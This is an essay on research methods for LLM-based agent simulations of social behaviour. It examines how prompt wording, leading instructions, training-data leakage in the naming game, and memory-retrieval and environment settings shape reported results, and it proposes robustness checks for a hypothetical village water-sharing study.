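Williams and Hosseinichimeh posted their paper in August 2026, but the experiment is much older. They identify the language model only as "ChatGPT" and warn that the results may apply only to the version they used. They report that, as of June 2023, each run took about two hours and cost about $2. Their code also closely follows an earlier model of the same town, which used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, according to *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2023). The wording test therefore almost certainly ran on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would respond to "learns".

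Later work suggests that the broad pattern holds in other models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model made 462 decisions using the original prompt word for word. As in 2023, agents stayed home more when they had symptoms or when cases rose, and the response leveled off at high case numbers. It leveled off more sharply than in the original, with a coefficient of −1.77 on the squared term, compared with −0.65. Because the prompt was unchanged, the test doesn't show whether the wording matters.

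*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation with the same main title as the 2023 paper, compares 21 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most configurations, a given trait changed an agent's likelihood of staying home in the same direction, but the size of the effect differed several-fold. A model's size, version or release date didn't predict how its agents would behave as a group. The dissertation concludes that such simulations support qualitative claims better than quantitative ones. The wording test is consistent with this conclusion. Agents went out less as cases rose under every version of the prompt, but the share who went out depended on the version.

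The finding about names is limited because all the agents also had personality descriptions, which may have reduced the effect of the names. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) reports a similar result for political personas on a simulated social network. Removing the public biographies that other agents could see had little effect on the group, but removing the internal personas changed it substantially. Questionnaires showed that the agents were polarized before they interacted. A team with limited time should probably start by testing the wording of each agent's internal persona.

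### Five versions of one instruction

Zheng and colleagues tested wording on a wider range of situations. Their benchmark, REFLEX, recreates 30 classic experiments on groups of people, such as one testing whether the chance to punish freeloaders raises contributions to a common fund. Groups of 4 to 16 agents go through each experiment with and without the factor being tested. The score is the share of results that go in the same direction as in the human study, minus the share that go in the opposite direction. A score of 1 means every result matched, and 0 means matches and reversals were equally common.

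The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.453 with the original prompts. The researchers then wrote five approximate paraphrases of the shared instruction that sets up the agents' role, and changed nothing else. Scores with the paraphrases ranged from 0.220 to 0.593. The eight models in the main experiment ranged from 0.140 to 0.453, so rewording one instruction changed the score more than switching models did. Doubling the number of agents or giving them background material about the original studies moved the score by only 0.067 at most, and none of those shifts was statistically significant.

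| Version of the role instruction | Same direction as in people (of 30) | No effect | Opposite direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.453 |
| Worst paraphrase | 16.2 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 0.220 |
| Best paraphrase | 22.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.593 |

This is a better test than swapping a single word, because it covers 30 situations and measures the direction of an effect, which is what researchers most often want to know. But Zheng and colleagues report only two of the five scores, the highest and the lowest, and call those two the most representative. The highest and lowest of any five results will look far apart, and the confidence intervals don't correct for this selection. The paper also doesn't print the paraphrases, so readers can't judge whether they are equivalent or whether one dropped an important detail.

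The best paraphrase is the more worrying one for readers of other studies, because a team could try five wordings, report only the one that scored 0.593, and present a noticeably better simulator than the one it started with.

### How to test the wording of a study

No team can try every way of phrasing a prompt, but it can try enough to find out whether its result depends on the phrasing. For the village study, the test could go like this:

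1. Write down the claim and what would count against it. For example, the claim might be that most households keep to a shared limit by day ten.
2. Choose a text that every agent reads and write about eight versions of it. In some, keep the words and change the layout. In others, keep the layout and change the words. In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues point out that two variants are weaker evidence than a range of reasonable alternatives.
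3. Show the versions to people who don't know what the study is meant to find. Ask them whether a villager who followed this text would act differently from one who followed the original. Include a few pairs that do differ, such as "knows" and "learns", to check that the readers are paying attention. Drop any version that more than, say, one reader in five thinks would change behavior, and do this before running anything.
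4. Run every remaining version as a full simulation, with the same random seeds, on models from at least two companies. Questioning single agents is not enough, as the GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona showed.
5. Publish all the texts and the result for each one. Give the lowest and highest results and the number of versions that supported the claim. Next to them, give the spread among repeated runs of the original wording, because some of the difference between versions will be chance.

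Step 3 uses readers because researchers are poor judges of their own paraphrases. Researchers know what they meant, so they may not notice that one version gives an order where another only describes a character. A version that readers reject can still be worth running as a change to the study's design, but not as a paraphrase.

One objection to testing several wordings is the cost. At the prices Williams and Hosseinichimeh paid in 2023, eight wordings with five runs each would have cost about $80 per model, but doing the same for a town like Smallville could be extremely expensive. Ye and colleagues reply that the amount of testing should depend on the claim, so a team that only wants ideas for further research can do less than one that wants to advise a government.

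A small budget also goes further when the team spreads it over several wordings. Let σ_w² be the variance between wordings and σ_r² the variance between runs of the same wording. With *k* wordings and *n* runs of each, and treating the wordings as a random sample of reasonable ones, the variance of the overall average is:

σ_w² / *k* + σ_r² / (*kn*)

If a team can afford ten runs, *kn* is 10 however it divides them among wordings, so the last term stays the same. Running ten wordings once each divides σ_w² by ten, while running one wording ten times does not reduce it. The team will still want to repeat one wording a few times so it can tell variation between wordings from variation between runs of the same wording.

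Another objection is that people are sensitive to wording too, as survey designers know. Ye and colleagues agree that every empirical method has such sensitivities, but answer that other fields have developed routine checks for theirs. The checks don't require identical results from every version. If the limit on water appears under all eight wordings but the number of households that keep to it varies from eleven to eighteen, the team can still claim that most households comply, but it should give the range rather than a single figure. If the limit appears under only five of the eight, the team should report that, without dismissing the other three afterwards as bad prompts.

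A result can stay the same when the prompt is reworded and still be wrong. In one of the REFLEX experiments, agents voted one after another on a comment about library hours, to test whether a comment that starts with one upvote attracts more upvotes than one that starts with none, as happens with people. In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, all twelve agents upvoted the comment, whether it started with an upvote, a downvote or neither. A simulation like that could get a perfect score on a wording test because its agents give the same answer to everything.

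## Checking whether the prompt already contains the result

In the village study, the characters ignored the well until the team added a sentence asking them to consider how their actions affect the village. Testing eight careful paraphrases of the new prompt wouldn't reveal that the team had asked for much of what it later reported, because every paraphrase would contain the same request.

The prompt could also have contained the result in a less obvious way. Neighbors who share a scarce resource are a stock example in economics courses, and a model's training text contains many accounts of such cases, including ones where the neighbors agree on a limit. Even without the added sentence, the scenario might resemble those accounts closely enough for the model to reproduce that outcome.

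*The PIMMUR Principles* treats leading instructions and a model's recognition of the experiment as separate faults. A model can recognize a famous experiment from a neutral prompt, even after a team has deleted any leading instructions.

### Instructions that order the behavior

In 2024 Liu and colleagues published a simulation of how fake news spreads. Two agents start with a false story, agents meet at random, and the program records who believes the story after each round. The researchers examined whether such groups show confirmation bias, the human tendency to favor information that fits one's beliefs. They wrote in the prompt that people often have this bias and added "you should demonstrate a similar tendency".

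*The PIMMUR Principles* reports a rerun without that instruction. The share of agents who believed the story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%, a difference of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). When the researchers rephrased the prompts to check that the drop wasn't just a reaction to new wording, a gap of 16 points remained. They write that the convergence "largely collapsed", which slightly overstates the result, since the instruction accounts for about two-fifths of the original figure and a third of the agents still believed the story without it.

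They also reran a game of telephone in which 15 agents pass a message down a chain. The original prompt told agents to pass it on "as accurately as possible", and without that phrase the message drifted faster. A third group, told to be as inaccurate as possible, didn't differ significantly from the group with no accuracy instruction (P = 0.079). This is only weak evidence that the two groups behave alike, because the estimated difference between them was four times the difference between the accurate and uninstructed groups (0.044 against 0.011), though much less certain.

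A prompt can legitimately tell agents how to behave if the study varies that instruction so readers can see its effect. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) first let agents discuss topics such as climate change without an instruction to be biased, and found that they drifted toward the scientific consensus. When the researchers added confirmation bias to the prompts, opinions fragmented. This comparison supports a claim about what biased agents do as a group, but not a claim that the agents are biased by nature.

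Whether an instruction is leading depends on the claim being tested. Telling most agents to be selfish would spoil a general study of whether agents contribute to a common fund, but it would be the right design for a study of how selfish people behave.

### The naming game

The best-documented dispute about recognition concerns *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in May 2025. In the study, groups of agents play a naming game. At each step the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't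 mention a larger group.

Most groups had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The researchers tested four models and made 20 to 40 runs with each. Every model's groups agreed on a single letter, and three of the four models' groups did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The researchers also reported collective bias, meaning that groups favored one name even when individual agents showed no clear preference. They tested this with only two names, Q and M. Then they started groups in full agreement on one name and added committed agents, who always used the other name, to see how many it took to overturn the convention. In the table, the "strong" name is the one that groups settled on more often.

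| Model | First choices for the strong name | Runs that settled on it | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong name | Needed to overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

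The bias is clear in the three Llama models. It is doubtful in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The bias comes from how a model responds to its history. After one success, Llama 3.1 agents repeated the successful name 99.4% of the time, and after one failure they switched 97.3% of the time. After two failures, agents no longer treated the names alike. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%.

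The prompt contained part of the result, since it rewarded each pair for matching. It didn't specify agreement across the whole group or give a reason to prefer any letter. All three versions of the prompt printed in the paper also direct the agent's attention to past rounds, so results from them don't show whether groups would still agree without that direction.

### Did the code force the agents to agree?

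Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised one objection about the code and another about training data. In the classic naming game, a mathematical model that predates language models, each agent keeps a list of names. When two agents match, both delete every name except the one that matched. Barrie and Törnberg link to a line in NG_module.py and write that the simulation code contains this pruning rule, which would make it trivial that agents stick with a successful name.

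That line appears to belong to a different program. The critics link to a copy of the code in cjbarrie's *AI-norms*. According to its README, NG_module.py generates data for the classic mathematical model, while the language-model agents have their own mode and script. Consistent with this, the paper's supplement describes pruning only for the mathematical model, which served as a benchmark, whereas an agent's prompt keeps recent failures as well as successes. The 99.4% figure is also a measurement of what the model chose, and there would have been no choice to measure if the rule had been hard-coded.

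Oddly, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli didn't make this correction in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They defend the update rule as a standard part of the naming game and write that they implemented it accordingly. This leaves some doubt, which a reader can settle by checking how the agents' script builds its prompts.

Pruning wouldn't make agreement automatic. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) hard-coded the pruning in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. Their prompt contains an agent's list, a proposed word, and a question about whether to add the word to the list. If the model answers yes, the program deletes everything except that word from both agents' lists. If the model answers no, the program adds the word, unless it is already there. This is nearly the opposite of what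 the question implies, so it's worth reading the code as well as the prompt. According to the abstract, groups always reached consensus, but in the results, 150 agents using phi3:14b with very little randomness in its answers still had no common word after 175,000 interactions.

### Were the models reciting a textbook?

The objection about training data, which Barrie and Törnberg call data leakage, is more serious. If a model has learned from published research that players in such games settle on a convention, its agents may reproduce that finding. An observer who saw only the agents' choices couldn't tell whether they had done this or had developed a convention by playing the game.

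To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and many, though fewer, predicted the outcome. The answer they print, from GPT-4.1, gets all three questions right but doesn't use the term "naming game".

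The question about social science encourages the answer yes. The agents in the original study also could not have written such an essay, because the settings limited each answer to six tokens (word fragments) and the choice came first. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a model may still use what it knows without writing it out.

Flint Ashery and colleagues gave several answers, and they differ in strength:

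1. The literature can't tell an agent which name will win, because every name pays the same. This is correct, but it only protects the findings about which name wins. A model could still have learned that some name will.
2. The models didn't know they were in a group. The authors asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a population, and every answer was one player. When GPT-4.1 predicted convergence, it meant that two partners would settle down together. Agents that locked in their first success would make agreement across 24 players harder, since different pairs start with different names.
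3. Committed minorities can overturn a convention, although the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works. This is less convincing. An agent that keeps meeting committed players sees failures in its history, and anyone who knows coordination games would consider switching.
4. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established convention with no committed agents present. The authors single this out as a direct challenge to the leakage argument.
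5. Collective bias varies from model to model, which is hard to explain if they all recite the same research.
6. Recognizing a game when asked doesn't prove that a model uses the knowledge while playing. The authors admit that this is difficult to test conclusively.

Simple arithmetic strengthens the second answer. Suppose every agent repeated its name after a success and took its partner's name after a failure, which is nearly what Llama 3.1 agents did early on. When an M player met a Q player, they would swap names, leaving the number of M players unchanged, so the group could go on forever without agreeing. Agreement must therefore come from the exceptions to this rule and from how the model weighs older rounds, and the models' textbook answers cover neither.

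The fourth answer is the strongest. The researchers filled every agent's memory with five successful rounds of Q. The models' own output identified Q as the best next move, yet the group moved to M. So Llama 3.1 wasn't just following the advice to repeat what works. But the tendency toward M must still come from the model's parameters, and so from its training. The result is evidence against the idea that the model was reciting game theory, but it doesn't show how much of the group's behavior comes from other things the model learned.

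Later work by three of the same researchers and a colleague supports the fifth answer. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on eleven pairs of words. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his", although single agents from all four had nearly identical preferences. Some groups settled on the word that single agents liked less. For example, single Llama agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". The classic naming game can strengthen an individual preference but not reverse it, so the agents couldn't have taken this outcome from its published results.

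On this evidence, the pruning objection fails. Leakage can't fully explain the results either, because it accounts for neither the differences between models nor the reversals, but a more limited version of that objection still holds. The authors call it a natural inference that an agent should repeat a successful name, and a model trained on human writing may have learned this from game theory or from many ordinary examples of coordination. Researchers therefore can't use these groups to show how conventions arise among beings that don't already know what a convention is.

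### When recognition does no harm

Whether that limitation matters depends on the study's purpose. Flint Ashery and colleagues write that they want to know how groups of AI agents behave and don't treat the models as stand-ins for people. For that purpose, knowledge from training is part of the subject. If a company's purchasing agents recognize a bargaining problem and use the textbook strategy, they will presumably do the same in real negotiations, and a study that prevented them from recognizing it would describe agents unlike the ones in use.

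This defense holds only if the agents are about as likely to recognize the situation in use as in the study. A prompt with two players, two actions and a list of payoffs looks much more like a textbook exercise than an email thread about the price of steel does. A team that studies deployed agents should therefore test them on material that resembles their actual work.

Agents may match human data because they respond to incentives as people do, or because the human data were in the training text. The difference matters for claims about people, because only the first would help predict what people do in a new situation. In a press release from City St George's, the London university where two of the authors work, Baronchelli says that AI negotiates and aligns over shared behaviors "just like us". Training-data leakage is a much greater threat to that statement than to the paper's main claims.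 The paper's results don't support that statement either, since the committed group needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero to two-thirds of the population, compared with about a quarter in a well-known experiment on people.

People can recognize experiments too. Barrie and Törnberg point to research showing that economics students are more likely to play games the way theory predicts. But researchers can recruit people who have never taken economics, while they can't easily find a capable language model that has never encountered it.

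Agreement that seems spontaneous may also come from a default answer that all the copies share. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, groups agreed on A because nearly every agent preferred A from the start. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar naming game and at first concluded that the agents didn't negotiate at all. In five models, agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first twenty interactions. But every agent saw the names in the same order, and the program also substituted the first name whenever it couldn't read an answer. After Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order and changed the substitute to a random name, those models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree. Previously they had agreed by the fiftieth, the earliest point at which the program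 could detect agreement. Most groups still chose quickly, because the copies shared a preference for certain names, but the order of the list had hidden some real negotiation.

### Telling a memorized answer from a calculated one

The same study shows why it isn't enough to ask a model whether it recognizes an experiment. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models that anyone can download, using five classic games. A model's ability to name a game did not predict any of the behavior measured in that game.

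Changing the payoffs is more informative, because memory and calculation then lead to different choices. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the other player refuses, both normally get nothing, but people often refuse offers below about a third. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage may rule this game out for language models. In informal tests, most models' responses cited the literature as the basis for their choices.

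Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing paid 40 points. A player who follows the payoffs should now refuse anything below 40, while a player who copies the human pattern would still accept 33 or 37. At first the change revealed little, because the models also made the offers and most never offered an amount in that range. Bin Tareaf then presented a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points, and the models came apart:

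| Model | Offers of 10 to 30 | Offers of 33 and 37 | Offers of 40 or more | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Follows the payoffs |
| Qwen3-32B | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Copies the human pattern |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Ignores the payoffs |

Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for step-by-step reasoning, used the cutoff implied by the payoffs. The explanation for Qwen3-32B is plausible but uncertain, because the model had no clear cutoff in the ordinary game, where a memorized human cutoff should have shown up first. All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

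In another variant, Bin Tareaf changed a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points than defecting. Qwen3-32B agents cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected 32% of the time in the last. Defecting at the end is textbook advice for the ordinary game, but here it only lowered their scores.

Bin Tareaf also rewarded players of the naming game for choosing different names, and reports that conventions still formed. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a sign of robustness, but agents that followed the payoffs should have stopped agreeing, so they may have been recalling the game's known outcome.

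### How to test a prompt

For the village study, the checks could go in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Mark every sentence that a villager could obey by doing what the paper reports. Delete it and rerun the full simulation several times. Here that means removing the request to consider the village. Add a version with a neutral sentence of similar length, so that any difference isn't just a reaction to a shorter prompt. A version with the opposite request shows how far instructions can push the agents, but it can't replace the deletion. If rationing appears only with the original sentence, the finding is that agents ration water when someone asks them to think of others.
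2. Ask the model what is being studied. In a separate session, show it the exact instructions, without any results, and ask what it thinks their purpose is. Only then ask whether it knows of similar research and what ending it expects. Repeat this about ten times with each model in the study. *The PIMMUR Principles* used a test of this kind in its audit, where six recent models identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. Also search the agents' stated reasons during the runs for names of theories. Recognition is a reason to do the remaining tests, not proof that the result is an artifact.
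3. Shuffle anything that all the copies see in the same order, such as a list of possible rules for the well. Check what the program does with answers it can't read.
4. Change the payoffs so that the familiar ending is a mistake. For example, the well could refill every night and any water left in it could spoil. Villagers who respond to their situation should take as much as they can use. If they still agree on two buckets each, they are probably following the story. Make sure that the agents actually face choices where the two explanations predict different behavior.
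5. Try a game with no familiar ending. Perhaps the well gives water only on days when an odd number of households visit it. Work out beforehand what the payoffs favor, then see what the group does.

When a test changes several things at once, it is hard to tell which change caused the result. In a study of friendships and enmities, *The PIMMUR Principles* tested whether agents form the patterns that a well-known theory calls balanced, such as treating an enemy's enemy as a friend. The original prompts listed who liked whom, and agents sometimes cited the theory in their reasoning. When the researchers hid the list and made agents work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. This may be because agents no longer recognized the theory, or because they didn't know who their friends' enemies were and so couldn't take them into account. A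 better comparison would keep the list and change only the features that let agents recognize the theory.

Barrie and Törnberg favor an entirely new game because they doubt that new labels can hide a familiar structure. They acknowledge that such a game is hard to invent, since it must be both unknown and worth studying. A new game also has no human results to compare with until someone runs it on people. And if agents fail at it, they may have misunderstood the rules. Flint Ashery and colleagues checked for this by asking their agents about the rules, their past moves and their scores, and most models answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. The village team should ask similar questions before it concludes that its agents can ration water only when they know the story.

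## Choosing memory settings and environment rules

A generative agent can act only on what the program puts in its prompt. Suppose Tomas promises Ines on day three to take no more than two buckets. If the program doesn't retrieve that promise on day six, the promise has no effect on what either of them does at the well that day. The memory settings determine which past events reach the prompt, and the rules of the environment determine which events can happen. Changing either one can change a study's result, even if the instructions stay the same.

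### How the program scores a memory

Park and colleagues' program gives every stored memory a score and fills the prompt from the top of the ranking:

score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the program stores the memory. The prompt asks how "poignant" the event is, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as an example of a 10.
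- Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers and calculates how nearly the two lists point in the same direction.

The program then rescales each component so that the agent's lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the *α*s) to 1.

Suppose one of the people Isabella invited is deciding what to do on the afternoon of the party, and the prompt has room for one more memory. The candidates are the invitation from the day before and some small talk from an hour ago.

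| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score with equal weights | Score with importance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Small talk | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

With equal weights, the model reads the small talk and the guest stays at home. Doubling the weight on importance makes the model read about the party instead, but any weight above 8/7, or about 1.14, would do the same. A paper that used 1.2 instead of 1 probably wouldn't explain the choice, and few readers would object.

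The weights matter only when some memories have to be left out of the prompt. Prompts could hold far less text in 2023 than they can now, so a team today could avoid some of these choices by including more. But Park and colleagues also selected memories because a full record can distract the model. When they summarized all of Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, she gave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness. With selected memories, she talked about making people feel welcome.

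### What the published values do

Before rescaling, a decay factor of 0.995 an hour reduces recency slowly. A memory last retrieved 24 hours ago keeps 0.995²⁴ = 0.89 of its recency, compared with 0.29 at a factor of 0.95. Rescaling changes this comparison. The last column below assumes that the agent's memories range from one retrieved just now to one last retrieved 48 hours ago.

| Hourly decay | Recency after 24 hours | Recency after 48 hours | The 24-hour memory after rescaling |
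|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Even with the gentle setting, a day-old memory loses more than half of its recency score, because the program stretches the range from 0.79 to 1 over the whole scale. The oldest memory gets 0 under either setting. Recency can therefore separate two memories by as much as importance can in a two-day run, although a reader who sees 0.995 in a methods section could easily conclude that it hardly matters.

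Each time the program retrieves a memory, it also resets that memory's recency score. If last night's quarrel at the well enters Ines's prompt this morning, it counts as fresh again and is more likely to return at noon. Meanwhile, the score of a promise that just missed the cutoff keeps falling. Two runs that differ in one early retrieval can therefore lead the same agent to recall different events later.

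Rescaling also changes how much each score matters when the weights are equal. Suppose the model has rated all of Ines's memories between 1 and 3. A memory rated 3 gets the full importance score of 1. Then her sister dies, and the model rates that memory 10. The memories rated 3 drop to (3 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.22, so an agreement about water now scores only slightly higher on importance than a swept floor. Recency and relevance now largely determine how her other memories rank against each other, even though nobody changed a setting.

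The last published value is the reflection threshold. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the program shows the model the agent's 100 latest records, asks for the three most salient questions that can be answered from them, and stores the conclusions the model draws. Agents in Smallville reflected two or three times a day. An agent reflects after about 75 events if their ratings average 2, and after about 30 if they average 5. An agent in a dramatic village would therefore form general opinions about its neighbors more than twice as often as one in a quiet village. The same would happen if the agent's model simply gave higher ratings.

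### Other programs remember differently

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the three-part score as still influential. However, studies that say they "used the memory of Park and colleagues" may have used different versions of it. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory*, a ready-made version in a popular programming toolkit, gives importance a default weight of 0.15. That may not be directly comparable with Park and colleagues' weight of 1, because the two programs may scale their components differently, but a team that accepts the default has still made a choice, perhaps without noticing. The *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* in Mesa-LLM, a library for agent-based models, says that its version "is not a strict copy of the original code".

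Other studies do not use this formula. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents who share a lake get ten memories, selected by recency and the current phase of the simulation. In *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building such simulations, one social-media experiment kept a chat history with a window of five and another kept a buffer of three.

*GASim* (2026) uses a retrieval rule that favors strongly opinionated memories, on the grounds that these influence social interaction more than neutral ones do. That may well be true of people, but in a study of polarization, the rule would give agents the most extreme things they had heard. Researchers would need a run with an ordinary retrieval rule to find out how much of the polarization came from this.

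### Changing memory in a group

Experiments that vary the retrieval step in a group of interacting agents are hard to find. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one, using agents with the same three-part score. The researchers first had eight software engineers choose between three candidate outputs at each step of an agent's life, including the importance rating. For that rating, the engineers' choices matched the model's top choice only 29.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. The models' ratings of what is worth remembering therefore differed from the engineers' preferences.

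Gao and colleagues then replaced only the part of the program that rates importance, aiming to improve it. They ran five models through ten social events with four to eight agents each, three times per event. Two language models scored the agents' behavior from 1 to 5 on five measures, such as whether the agents were in the right place at the right time. Of the 25 average scores, 14 rose and 11 fell, with changes ranging from −0.17 to +0.22. Training three of the models on people's choices at every step raised all of their scores, by 0.23 to 1.14 points.

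Gao and colleagues conclude that retrieval is only one part of the process, since an agent with the right memories can still plan badly. That fits the data, but the test doesn't show that retrieval settings are harmless. The researchers reported the changes without confidence intervals, didn't vary the weights or the decay, and had judges rate how well agents behaved, not what the group ended up doing. In the example above, the guest who goes to the party and the one who doesn't could both earn a good score for sensible behavior.

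Memory length has a much larger effect in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026). The researchers put 100 agents on a flat map, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate with or defect against everyone nearby in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers varied only how many past encounters with each neighbor the prompt listed.

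| Past encounters in the prompt | Cooperation, with personalities | Average number of neighbors, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 | 51% |

Each row averages ten runs for agents with personalities and three for agents without. With no memory, the agents gathered in large cooperative clusters. With memory of one past encounter, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and with three, the agents scattered and nearly all defected. A team that tested only one setting could have reported that AI agents build cooperative communities, or the opposite, depending on whether it chose zero or three.

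Hishiki and colleagues trace the decline to how the model interprets its history. They used a program to score the emotional tone of the agents' stated reasons and found that sentences about the past became more negative as memory grew longer. This was already true in the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled into cooperation or defection, so the agents weren't just describing an already bad situation. But some defections had occurred by then, and a longer memory contains more of them. The tone may reflect what was in the memory as much as a tendency of the model to interpret it negatively.

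A rule of the environment probably contributed to the collapse. To keep some randomness in the game, the program flipped each agent's choice with a probability of 3% at every step. An agent with 17.6 neighbors would see at least one of them flipped in about 41% of steps. With a memory of three, an accidental defection stays in the prompt for the next three encounters instead of disappearing at the next step, and the model cannot distinguish it from a deliberate one. Rerunning the experiment without the flips would show how much of the collapse comes from remembered accidents. The result also comes from a single model, as the revised paper omits results from a second, smaller one pending further validation.

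The format of the history seems to matter less than its length. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues showed agents the earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation between any two formats was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. Only the GPT-5.2 difference was statistically significant. The effect was small for three of the models but may not be for Gemini, whose difference was more than twice as large as GPT-5.2's but was not significant because its runs varied more. In Claude Haiku 4.5, all six differences between formats were smaller when two agents played each other than when agents played fixed opponents, while in Gemini two of the six were larger.

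### When agents store their own conclusions

The program retrieves an agent's reflections as if they were facts, even when they are wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested what happens when reflections are wrong in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. In each task, a single agent did simulated household chores, online shopping or science exercises, so the results don't cover groups of agents.

The researchers compared agents that stored raw records of past attempts with agents that stored rules drawn from those records, using three models and three sets of tasks. Agents that stored rules did worse than agents that stored only records in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, and so did agents that stored both. Average success was 53.5% with records, 49.0% with rules and 49.3% with both. A fourth design reached 59.9% by keeping the records, having the model write fresh advice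 for a task when that seemed useful, and discarding the advice afterward. The paper's title overstates these results, because adding raw records to a standard agent improved its performance in all nine combinations.

Wang and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes an agent's action, the record of that action goes into memory, and the model draws the same faulty rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't help if the records it influenced remain.

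Something similar could happen in the village. Suppose that on day two the model generates a reflection that Tomas takes more than his share, based on one bad morning. Ines's agent then confronts him, he answers sharply, and the quarrel becomes evidence for the next reflection. The error could also spread through gossip, and Tomas might start taking more because his neighbors treat him as a thief. Nobody seems to have measured this in a group. Wang and colleagues' tasks had right answers, but an unfair opinion in the village wouldn't always be a fault, since people form unfair opinions of their neighbors too. Still, a team that reports a feud should check whether it also appears with reflections switched off.

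### What the environment settles in advance

Some patterns follow from the rules before any agent makes a choice. In the village study, each of these could produce a result that looks like social behavior:

- **Permitted actions.** The team never programmed a way to steal water at night, so its villagers are honest by construction. What the program does with an unreadable answer is also a rule. Ye and colleagues counted it as a defection, while Hishiki and colleagues counted it as cooperation. In the second case this affected fewer than 1% of decisions, but with a model that often garbles its answers, the two defaults would push cooperation in opposite directions.
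- **Meetings.** If each villager talks to one other villager a day, the number who know about a proposal can at most double daily. It then takes at least five days to reach all twenty, however talkative they are. A meeting hall can do it in one evening.
- **Visibility.** Villagers can shame Tomas for taking four buckets only if the program shows them his buckets. If it shows only the water level, they can know that somebody took too much but not who.
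- **Payoffs and supply.** Suppose the well refills by 60 buckets a day and each of the twenty villagers draws between one and four buckets at random. They take 50 a day on average, so the well doesn't run dry, and a paper about how they saved it would have nothing to explain.

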